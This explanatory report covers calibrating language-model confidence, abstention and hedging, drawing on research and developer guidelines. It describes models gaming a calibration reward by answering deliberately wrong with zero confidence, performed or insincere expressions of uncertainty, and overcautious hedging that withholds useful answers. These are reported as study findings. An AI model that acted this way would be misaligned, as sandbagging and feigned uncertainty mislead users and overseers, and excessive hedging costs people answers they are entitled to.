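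Abstaining when confidence is low can reduce accuracy on the remaining answers. Suppose each answer's score is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, and these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 0.5, 69% of the answers are right, and abstaining whenever confidence is below 1 raises accuracy on the rest to 82%. If the curve is centred on −0.5, only 31% are right, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 18%, because more confident answers are more often wrong. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for symmetric curves.

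Abstaining improved accuracy in every group after a training method had evened out accuracy between the groups. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. The classifiers in this study were much simpler than current language models and couldn't see the groups at test time. A developer who knows each question's domain can also correct confidence separately in each domain.

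### Repairs and the data they need

The simplest repair is a separate *calibration map* for each domain, a function that turns the model's raw confidence $c$ into an estimate of accuracy $c'$. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a common form called Platt scaling:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

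The two numbers $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to graded answers. A few hundred answers can be enough to fit only two numbers, but they have to come from the domain where the curve will be used. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve for Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 500 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. With a threshold of 65%, the model was right on 77% of the new TriviaQA questions it answered. When they used the same curve on NQ-Open, another collection of short factual questions, only 37% of the answers that passed the threshold were right.

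Their automatic grading marked some valid answers as wrong, which exaggerates the errors on both collections. But even after they corrected the grades on the answers they reviewed by hand, the model would have scored higher on NQ-Open by always abstaining. They also trained a better judge of the model's answers on 8,000 graded examples from TriviaQA. At the same threshold, it raised accuracy among the answers given on NQ-Open to 54%, still short of 65%. If a map fitted on one set of trivia questions can fail on another, a developer shouldn't expect one fitted on general law to work for a small country's tax law.

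Separate maps might also give different figures for the same question when domains overlap. For example, a question in Amharic about a little-known tax rule belongs with legal questions, Amharic questions and rare subjects. Multicalibration instead produces a single confidence figure for each answer, and these figures have to be right on average in every group on a chosen list. A typical algorithm finds a group and a confidence level where accuracy and confidence differ by more than some tolerance, shifts the confidence of those answers to match their accuracy, and repeats until no such gap remains. The process has to end because correcting a cell (one group at one confidence level) with a share $s$ of the answers and a gap $g$ lowers the Brier score by $s g^2$, and the score can't go below zero.

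Multicalibration needs less data than a separate calibration map for every combination of groups, because each answer counts towards every group it belongs to. It still needs enough graded answers in each cell, meaning one group at one confidence level. With 100 answers in a cell, the measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. If a group has only 20 graded answers spread evenly over five confidence levels, each cell has four, which is too few to tell a real gap between confidence and accuracy from chance. To cover a combination such as legal questions in Amharic, multicalibration also needs it listed as its own group, even if legal questions and Amharic questions are each listed already.

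*Conformal abstention* chooses the threshold directly and comes with a guarantee. A developer grades $n$ answers and raises the threshold until $e$, the number of wrong answers still above it, satisfies

$$\frac{e+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

The chance that the next question receives a wrong answer is then at most $\alpha$, provided it comes from the same source as the graded questions. For $\alpha = 5\%$, up to four wrong answers may pass the threshold if there are 99 graded answers, and none may pass if there are 20. With fewer than 19 graded answers, no threshold qualifies and the model has to abstain on every question.

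Terven and colleagues stress that the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. A model that answers a tenth of the questions and gets half of those wrong satisfies a 5% limit. The limit also applies to the average across domains. If 90% of questions come from A and 10% from B, error rates of 3% in A and 23% in B average out to 5%. Protecting people who ask about B requires a separate threshold for B, set using graded answers from B. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a rule that limits the share of wrong answers among those given, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

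All these repairs need graded answers from the domain in question.

### Combining a few graded answers with a rating

With only a few graded answers, a developer can combine them with what is known about similar domains. Suppose tax lawyers have graded 20 of the model's answers in domain B and found 12 right. The raw figure is 60%, but another 20 answers might easily have given 50% or 70%. The developer can start from a *prior*, an estimate made before seeing any results from B, and treat it as if it were a number of answers already graded. If the prior accuracy is $m$ and it counts as $k$ answers, then after $n$ graded answers, $r$ of them right, the estimate is

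$$\hat a = \frac{km + r}{k + n}.$$

This is the standard update for a beta distribution, a common way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Yeh and colleagues apply it to readers' impressions of hedged statements and describe $k$ as the prior's effective sample size.

The prior depends on how well the domain was taught. Suppose that, in the domains evaluators have tested, the model averages 85% in well-taught ones and 65% in thinly taught ones, and that either prior counts as much as ten graded answers. The estimate for B is then $(8.5 + 12)/30 = 68\%$ if the developer treats it as well taught and $(6.5 + 12)/30 = 62\%$ if the developer treats it as thinly taught. The table shows how these estimates change as graded answers accumulate.

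| Graded answers in B | Right | Estimate from the 85% prior | Estimate from the 65% prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 85% | 65% | 20.0 points |
| 20 | 12 | 68% | 62% | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 62 | 64% | 62% | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 310 | 62% | 62% | 0.4 points |

Supervision strength therefore matters a lot before anyone has tested a domain, but hardly at all after a few hundred graded answers. The estimate for a weakly supervised domain can also rise quickly from a low prior. If 19 of the 20 answers had been right, it would have risen from the 65% prior to 85%.

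The choice of prior changes what the model does only if the threshold lies between the two estimates. After 20 graded answers, a model with a threshold of 65% would answer under one prior and abstain under the other. It would answer under both priors with a threshold of 50%, and abstain under both with a threshold of 75%. A developer using either of those two thresholds therefore doesn't need to settle how well B was taught.

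The worth of the prior shouldn't be a guess either. It depends on how much accuracy varies among similar domains. If their average is $m$ and the standard deviation of their true accuracies is $s$, then

$$k = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1.$$

If accuracy across thinly taught domains averages 65% with a standard deviation of about 14 points, the prior carries as much weight as roughly ten answers. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the prior would carry as much weight as 90 answers, and getting 12 out of 20 right would lower the estimate only from 65% to 64%. A developer who has tested just a few such domains can't estimate the standard deviation $s$ well, and should check whether other plausible values would change the decision.

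The formula also assumes that the graded answers are independent. If half of the 20 questions depend on the same tax rule, the prior should get more weight than the formula gives it.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A developer with a calibrated estimate can apply the threshold in software. A chat user can only ask the model to abstain when it is unsure, so the result depends on whether the model follows that instruction.

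*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models would abstain when told the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost up to 100. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, but the models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

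The researchers then decided for each model when to answer, by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence. Every model's score improved. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Their stated confidence was too high, so even the correct threshold let through too many wrong answers.

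Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable result with four other models. They gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four answer options and told it to choose a fifth option, abstaining, if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. All four models abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when their confidence, measured beforehand without the option to abstain, was lower.

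The models did not apply the threshold accurately, however. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was about

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6,$$

where $c$ is its confidence in per cent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = c$. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. The slope was 1.05 for a DeepSeek model, which is close to the ideal of 1, and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3.

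The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They took the difference between its activations on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then used that difference to shift its activations on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when shifted towards low confidence and 7% when shifted towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence helps cause abstention.

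GPT-4o abstained too often, while the models in the penalty test answered too often. Differences in the models, questions and prompt wording may each explain part of this. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and described abstaining as asking an expert system for advice, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Gemma was very sensitive to wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

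Zong and colleagues tested telling a model the payoffs for its answers, including a reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns $R$ points, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and abstaining earns $\gamma$, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $(\beta+\gamma)/(R+\beta)$. The table compares that threshold with GPT-5 mini's behavior on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had prevented an error.

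| Payoff for right / wrong / abstaining | Correct threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, which is consistent with the penalty test. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still answered many questions when abstaining would have earned it 40 times as much. So the payoffs influence the model, but it doesn't use them to calculate whether to answer.

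The full method, I-CALM, combines the +1/−1/+0.4 payoffs with a request for stated confidence and five short principles about honesty and evidence. On PopQA, it cut the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%, but the share of questions the model answered also fell, from 97% to 56%. The error reduction was larger for the least popular third of subjects than for the most popular third, so the method helps more on subjects that models tend to know less about. But with a threshold of 70%, at most 30% of the answers should have been wrong. When the researchers instead ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%, only 32% were wrong.

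Models may abstain too rarely even when they contain information that could be used to decide better. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to decline. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (average AUROC 0.81), but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers traced this to a small set of components. Those that promote answering act in the early layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier based on these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often. The experiment bears only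 indirectly on obscure domains, because it didn't involve stated thresholds and a question without an answer differs from one whose answer the model doesn't know.

Training can make a model follow an accuracy target more closely, but not equally well in every domain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models to meet an accuracy target stated in the prompt. For the smaller model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from 19% to 49% and accuracy on the questions it answered from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The table shows three of those benchmarks for the larger model. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. The third column, calculated from the second, shows what the shortfall would have been if abstaining had not improved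 accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with no abstaining | Shortfall if abstaining had not helped | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27% | 23 points | 0 points |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist knowledge) | 20% | 28 points | 21 points |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 8% | 38 points | 37 points |

In mathematics, the model abstained on the right problems and met every target, although it could solve only about a quarter of them. On the short factual questions, it gave fewer answers as the target rose, but those answers were hardly more reliable. Its training questions were half mathematics problems and half multi-step questions about Wikipedia topics, so the result fits the idea that confidence is less useful where feedback was thin. He et al. suggest instead that errors on the factual questions come from missing knowledge and leave the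 model little to choose between. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not include a model trained to abstain on obscure facts.

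## Telling the user how far to rely on an answer

When a model's confidence passes the threshold for answering, the user still needs to know how far to rely on the answer. A model with a 62% chance of being right can state that figure, write "I think", point to the part most likely to be wrong, or give the answer without qualification. The companies that train the models have published instructions about this choice.

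### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI wants the model to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does. The model should consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

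OpenAI's guidance lists several causes of uncertainty: limited knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions with no definitive answer, and predictions about the future. Weak training feedback isn't on the list, but it could leave the model with less knowledge or worse reasoning. The guidance therefore supports hedging more where the model is wrong more often, but not hedging further just because the feedback was weak.

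Two of OpenAI's examples show why a hedge shouldn't depend on the subject alone. In both, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, which is a 32-character code computed from the text. The code for "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so OpenAI wants the model to give it plainly and treats "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorised the code for "gremlin", so OpenAI wants it to say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. The two cases differ in how often the answer appeared in text, which is a matter of pretraining rather than feedback.

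OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An October update reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

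Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. It tells the model not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. Applying the extra discount would break this rule, because a model that has good grounds for 62% but conveys 52% is understating its confidence.

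The rule is harder to apply in domain B of the earlier example, where the model states 90% confidence and is right 62% of the time. If the model really is 90% confident, reporting that figure is sincere but badly calibrated. To be both sincere and well calibrated, as Anthropic requires, the model has to treat its record in the domain as evidence, and someone has to give it that record.

Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people. Hedging because of real doubt is not cowardice, but a model that answered every question in a weakly supervised domain with "it depends" would come close to it, especially if it had a good answer to some of them.

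### When a hedged answer is the best one

OpenAI's ranking gives an order but no amounts, and the amounts decide when to hedge. Let a plain right answer be worth 1 and no answer 0. A hedged right answer is worth $h$, which is less than 1 because the user may waste time checking it or ignore it. A hedged wrong answer costs $g$, and a plain wrong answer costs a larger amount, $k$. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, a hedged answer has a higher expected value than both alternatives when

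$$\frac{g}{g+h} \;<\; q \;<\; \frac{k-g}{(k-g)+(1-h)}.$$

The model should abstain below this range and answer plainly above it. With the invented values $h = 0.7$, $g = 1$ and $k = 3$, the range runs from 59% to 87%. The table shows the expected value of each kind of answer.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | **0.96** | 0.68 | 0 |
| 88% (domain A) | **0.52** | 0.50 | 0 |
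| 62% (domain B) | −0.52 | **0.05** | 0 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.15 | **0** |

So the model should answer plainly in A and hedge in B. If it lowered its confidence in B to 52% because feedback was weak, it would abstain, and users would lose answers that were slightly better than nothing. Higher stakes call for more hedging at the same confidence. If the penalty for a plain wrong answer were 10 instead of 3, the model would hedge up to 97% confidence instead of 87%, and so would hedge in A too.

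The range disappears if $g \geq hk$. Hedging helps only if it preserves a larger share of a right answer's value than of a wrong answer's harm. A hedge that makes users ignore half of all answers, right and wrong alike, halves both the benefit and the harm, so either answering plainly or abstaining is always at least as good. Hedges become useful when they prompt users to check answers, because checking removes the wrong ones and keeps the right ones.

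### Four ways to answer a tax question

Suppose a baker asks at what annual turnover a business must register for value-added tax in a small country. The model's best answer is 40,000 in the local currency, and it is right on 62% of questions like this one. (The example is invented.)

| Form | Wording | What the baker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "40,000. I'd put that at about 60%." | Weigh the risk against the cost of checking |
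| Verbal hedge | "I think it's 40,000." | Consider checking |
| Specific weak point | "It was 40,000 when I last had information, but budgets often change it." | Look at the latest budget |
| Note on training | "It's 40,000, but I've had little correction on this country's tax law." | Be more careful with the whole subject, by an unknown amount |

A number is the easiest form for the user to act on and for an evaluator to test. Suppose a mistake would cost the baker 1,000 and an accountant charges 200 to check the answer. If the stated chance that the answer is right is 62%, relying on it has an expected cost of 380, so checking is worthwhile. At 88%, the expected cost is 120, so checking isn't worthwhile. But the number is only as good as the model's calibration in the domain, and an overconfident "90%" would lead the baker to skip a check that was needed.

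OpenAI nevertheless tells its models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. By default, they should use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" when they have a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. These phrases suit conversation, but they cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a model says "I think" both when its answer is 62% likely to be right and when it is 85% likely. If the baker takes the phrase to mean 75%, he or she will pay the accountant to check both answers, even though at 85% the check costs more than it saves.

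A model can express uncertainty about a quantity by giving a less precise figure. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100" or "100–150" and rejects "127", because the exact figure suggests precision that the model lacks. A range works less well for a legal threshold. The baker needs to know whether the business's turnover is above or below the threshold, and a range that includes that turnover doesn't answer the question.

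Some answers go to a program instead of a person. OpenAI wants those answers in exactly the format requested, with no surrounding text, so the model has nowhere to add "I think". A developer who needs to know the model's confidence has to include a field for it in the format.

Naming the weak point in an answer tells the user where to check. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model reaches a flawed solution to a competition mathematics problem, adds that it relied on an assumption that may be false, and offers to keep working. OpenAI counts this as a minor issue, but counts the same kind of failure without the warning as a violation. How much such a warning helps depends on how often it names the real source of error. Suppose a model gets 38 of every 100 tax questions wrong, 30 of them because its figures are outdated. If a warning leads users to check the latest budget, they will correct those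 30 and end up with the right threshold in 92 cases. If outdated figures cause only 10 of the errors, they will end up with the right threshold in 72. A developer can test this by grading a sample of answers and counting how often the warning matched the mistake.

If the model can search, it should look up the threshold first. In OpenAI's example, a model asked about Paraguay's population should search the web instead of giving an old census figure as current. Searching can remove the doubt, while hedging only tells the user about it, although the model may still misread what it finds.

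### Whether a model can report how little it was corrected

"I've had little correction on this subject" is a claim about a training record that the model can't access, and the user can't tell whether the claim is true.

The developer can supply the missing information. Anthropic plans to supplement the constitution with more specific guidelines, and expects some of them to help Claude calibrate its responses in specialised domains. The company says it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal. Accuracy figures by domain would be a good example. A business that builds on someone else's model could include its own test results in the instructions it gives the model, even if it knew nothing about how the model was trained.

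With such information, the statement could be true but would still be less useful than the alternatives. The baker wants to know whether 40,000 is right. The amount of correction the model received in training is a poor guide to that, and its measured accuracy is a better one. If nobody has measured its accuracy, the model can say so, and the baker won't have to guess at the effects of training.

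A model without developer records could cite published research instead, for example by noting that language models often make mistakes about local tax rules. The user can look up the research, but it describes other models and may be out of date for the one giving the answer.

A note about a whole domain also doesn't help the baker tell which answers about tax are wrong. It may help someone decide whether to use the model for tax work at all, or which of two subjects needs more checking. Such a note fits best in the product's documentation or at the start of a conversation, with any doubts about individual answers next to those answers.

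### How readers respond to hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested verbal hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a preregistered experiment from 2024 with 404 participants. Participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the engine's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

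An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because participants relied less on the engine's wrong answers, though they still relied on some of them. The hedges were worthwhile because they reduced the harm from wrong answers more than they reduced the benefit from right ones. That result depends on the hedges appearing where the answers were more likely to be wrong. A model that hedged at random, or on every medical question, would give readers no reason to distrust one answer more than another.

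In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much people trust a model's answers. Participants read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates moved closer to the model's confidence.

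Wording that matches the model's confidence also passes on any errors in that confidence. If the model remains highly confident on obscure subjects, where it is less accurate, wording that faithfully expressed its confidence would mislead readers more than vague wording would. The developer therefore has to correct the model's confidence in each domain before choosing the wording.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate, so the length of a paragraph of caveats might offset part of its effect. These two experiments best support a short first-person hedge beside the doubtful claim. Neither tested a note about weak training feedback. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect, which gives some reason to doubt that a general remark about language models would change much, but only an experiment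 could settle that.

### The cost of hedging too much

An unnecessary hedge wastes the user's time or leads them to discard a right answer. In the table of expected values, hedging at 99% confidence lowers the expected score by 0.28 points per answer, while hedging at 88% lowers it by only 0.02. Excessive hedging therefore does the most harm where the model is most reliable, so a rule that adds a caveat to every answer would work worst in the subjects the model was taught best.

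But a rule that adds caveats based only on the subject has problems too. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid wishy-washy answers, needless disclaimers, and poor responses to medical, legal, financial or psychological questions caused by excessive caution. In several of these fields, expert feedback is expensive and probably scarce. A developer who told the model to hedge wherever feedback was weak could therefore produce the behaviour Anthropic wants to avoid, unless the hedges also depended on the individual answer.

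Commercial pressure works against hedges as well. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to its chat model GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. Users easily notice a caveat that wastes their time, but they often can't tell that one was missing until they discover the mistake. They are therefore likely to report too much hedging more reliably than too little, much as raters tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

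Ordinary hedges carry a little information about whether an answer is right. If the hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence* held in domain B, a hedged answer would have a 42% chance of being right and an unhedged one a 66% chance, compared with 62% for all answers. Readers who trusted every unhedged answer would be misled about a third of the time.

A good hedge adds detail. OpenAI gives the example of someone asking why one company wants to buy another. It rejects a reply that says the reason is hard to know and any answer is speculation. It prefers one that gives the reported reasons, separates them from possible ones, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. The second reply is no more certain than the first, but it tells the user what evidence exists.

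Questions about a model's own experiences are an extreme case of missing feedback, since no grader can check the answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, has a section titled "Excessive uncertainty about experiences". As quoted in *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, the section reports that the model often hedged explicitly when asked about its experiences. In other domains, a hedge is excessive if the model is right more often than its wording suggests. Evaluators can't measure accuracy here, so they can judge only how often the model hedges, how much space the hedges take up, and whether they fit the rest of its behaviour.

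*Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* raises the further worry that training might teach a model to express uncertainty it doesn't have. The post compares this with models trained to deny censored facts, which it argues don't believe their own denials. If the uncertainty were only a performance, it would also conflict with Anthropic's aim that Claude's values be "genuinely held".

OpenAI's policy is that its models should make no confident claim either way about their own consciousness and should acknowledge the debate if pressed. The company describes this as a practical default that it believes reflects the scientific consensus. A user who hears "I'm quite uncertain" from such a model learns about the developer's policy, and perhaps about the state of the debate, but very little about how the model assessed the evidence. The same problem would arise if a developer prescribed a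 single caveat for every question on land law, even though graders could have checked those answers.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Feedback is also weak on matters of value or taste, but here it is because raters have no agreed answer to compare replies with. OpenAI tells its models to present an opinion as inherently subjective instead of expressing uncertainty about it. Subjectivity and uncertainty are easy to confuse because "I think" can introduce either. "I think the threshold is 40,000" means that the figure may be wrong, while "I think the second poem is better" is a judgement that another reader could reasonably reject, however much evidence they had.

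In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI wants the model to admit that it can't predict her response, and treats "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a lie told to comfort him. This is a factual question about the future, so the model should express uncertainty. If he had asked whether she *should* forgive him, the model would have to present its answer as a view, and "I'm 60% sure she should" would be a strange reply. Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral claims, and a model could do the same, but nobody could check whether those probabilities were well calibrated.

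Presenting a view as an uncertain fact suggests that more evidence would settle it. Presenting a fact as a view does more harm, because it makes an error look like a difference of opinion. For example, if inheritance law clearly allows a sibling to contest a will, it is wrong to tell the user that "people see this differently."

Many requests involve both matters of taste and facts that anyone can check. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what the model thinks of their haiku, which doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. A good reply can call the poem fun, but should also point out the syllable count. OpenAI faults a reply that praises the poem and leaves out the count. Weak training feedback on poetry is no reason for the model to hedge about the syllable count, although it may have reason to if it often miscounts syllables.

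The developers want models to withhold their opinions on contested political subjects rather than hedge. Anthropic wants Claude by default to discuss the arguments about abortion without giving a personal opinion, partly because a system that talks to so many people could shift public opinion. It considers openly declining to share a view compatible with honesty, but not giving a deliberately vague answer. In OpenAI's 2025 example, the model says that it has no personal political beliefs and tries not to pick sides. "I'd rather not take a side on this" is easier to defend than that reply because it makes no claim about what the model believes.

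A model that withholds its view on a political question should still answer factual questions related to it. Whether a country should raise its minimum wage depends partly on values, but statisticians can estimate how many workers earn the minimum. The model should give that estimate with as much confidence as its record on employment statistics supports.

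## Training a model to match its confidence to each domain

A model can hedge appropriately in each domain only if its stated confidence matches how often it is right there. A calibration map can correct the confidence after the model states it. Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately, which helps users who see only the model's own words. This training needs graded answers, which are scarce in weakly supervised domains, so its success there depends largely on whether accurate confidence learned in one domain carries over to others.

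### Changing the labels on unfamiliar examples

A developer can start with the training examples whose answers the model doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns from them. When a question is familiar, pretraining has already linked it to its answer, and further training strengthens the link. When it is unfamiliar, there is little to strengthen. The model can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of response goes with unfamiliar questions in general. The best such response is

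$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i),$$

where $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the label or reward attached to example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" because it is the same for every question. They predicted that a model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model. In one version of the training data, the right answer was B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions and C for the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the model's choices moved towards the same split, whatever the right answer was. When the answers in training were spread evenly over A to D, the choices moved towards an even spread.

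Next, they trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, the second to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones, and the third to say "I don't know" equally often but to questions picked at random. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly said "I don't know". The third said it about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So to make a model hedge in the right places, a developer has to add hedged examples specifically for questions the model can't answer.

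Rewards work in the same way. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When they also took away 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a random guess among four options loses only 1.75 points on average. The model abstained on those questions when there was no penalty for doing so.

These test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the experiments don't show whether a model that learned to say "I don't know" about trivia would also say it about tax law. In an earlier paper, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did test for this kind of transfer. They had a model answer each training question, added "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, and trained the model on the result.

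The R-Tuning paper trained three models on half the subjects in each of two question sets, then tested them on both halves. The score measured how well a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary training in all six comparisons on the trained subjects, but in only four of six on the untrained ones. On the untrained subjects of MMLU, the largest model scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary training. On the untrained subjects of the other question set, a smaller model scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary training.

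R-Tuning also has a variant that doesn't need correct answers to choose which examples to mark as unsure. It asks the model each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers. A developer could use this to find doubtful questions where nobody can afford graders, but if the model repeated the same mistake every time, the variant would mark it "I am sure". In either version, the two labels can't express the difference between 62% and 85%.

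### Adding confidence to the reward

To teach a model finer distinctions, a developer can ask for a probability and reward its accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer and states its confidence $c$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

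$$R = y - (c - y)^2,$$

which is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability $a$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$a - (c-a)^2 - a(1-a) = a^2 - (c-a)^2.$$

In domain B of the earlier example, where $a$ is 0.62, the average reward under RLCR is 0.31 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.38 if it states 62%. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.62 in both cases, so the model would have no reason to change its stated confidence. RLCR would also tend to remove the extra discount for weak feedback, because stating 52% gives an average reward of only 0.37.

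The best attainable reward is $a^2$, which rises with accuracy, so the model also gains by answering better. This incentive depends on how heavily the developer weights the Brier score. With a weight of $k$, the best attainable reward becomes $a - k\,a(1-a)$. For $k = 2$ and $a = 0.3$, it is −0.12, so the model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

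Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do exploit this. They trained a small Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages, after removing some of the passages. Compared with training for correctness alone, giving the calibration reward a weight of 2 lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. With a weight of 1, as in RLCR, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Too strong a reward for calibration can therefore make a model stop attempting correct answers in the domains where it is weakest.

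Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with some passages removed, then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training. The six sets covered trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six untrained sets | Calibration error, six untrained sets |
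|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

This is close to a direct test of what happens when a model gets feedback on its confidence in one domain and none in others. RLCR nearly eliminated the error where it gave feedback. On new tasks, it reduced the error by 54% compared with correctness-only training, but the remaining error is not much smaller than the 28-point gap in domain B. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from the researchers' university, mentions a reduction of "up to 90 percent" and says the results cover both trained and new tasks, but the 90% applies only to the trained task.

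The pattern held for other models, though less consistently. With OLMo 2, RLCR lowered the error from 0.38 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.48 to 0.20 on the datasets not used in training. With Qwen3-8B, the error was still 0.23 on HotpotQA, higher than the 0.17 on the datasets not used in training.

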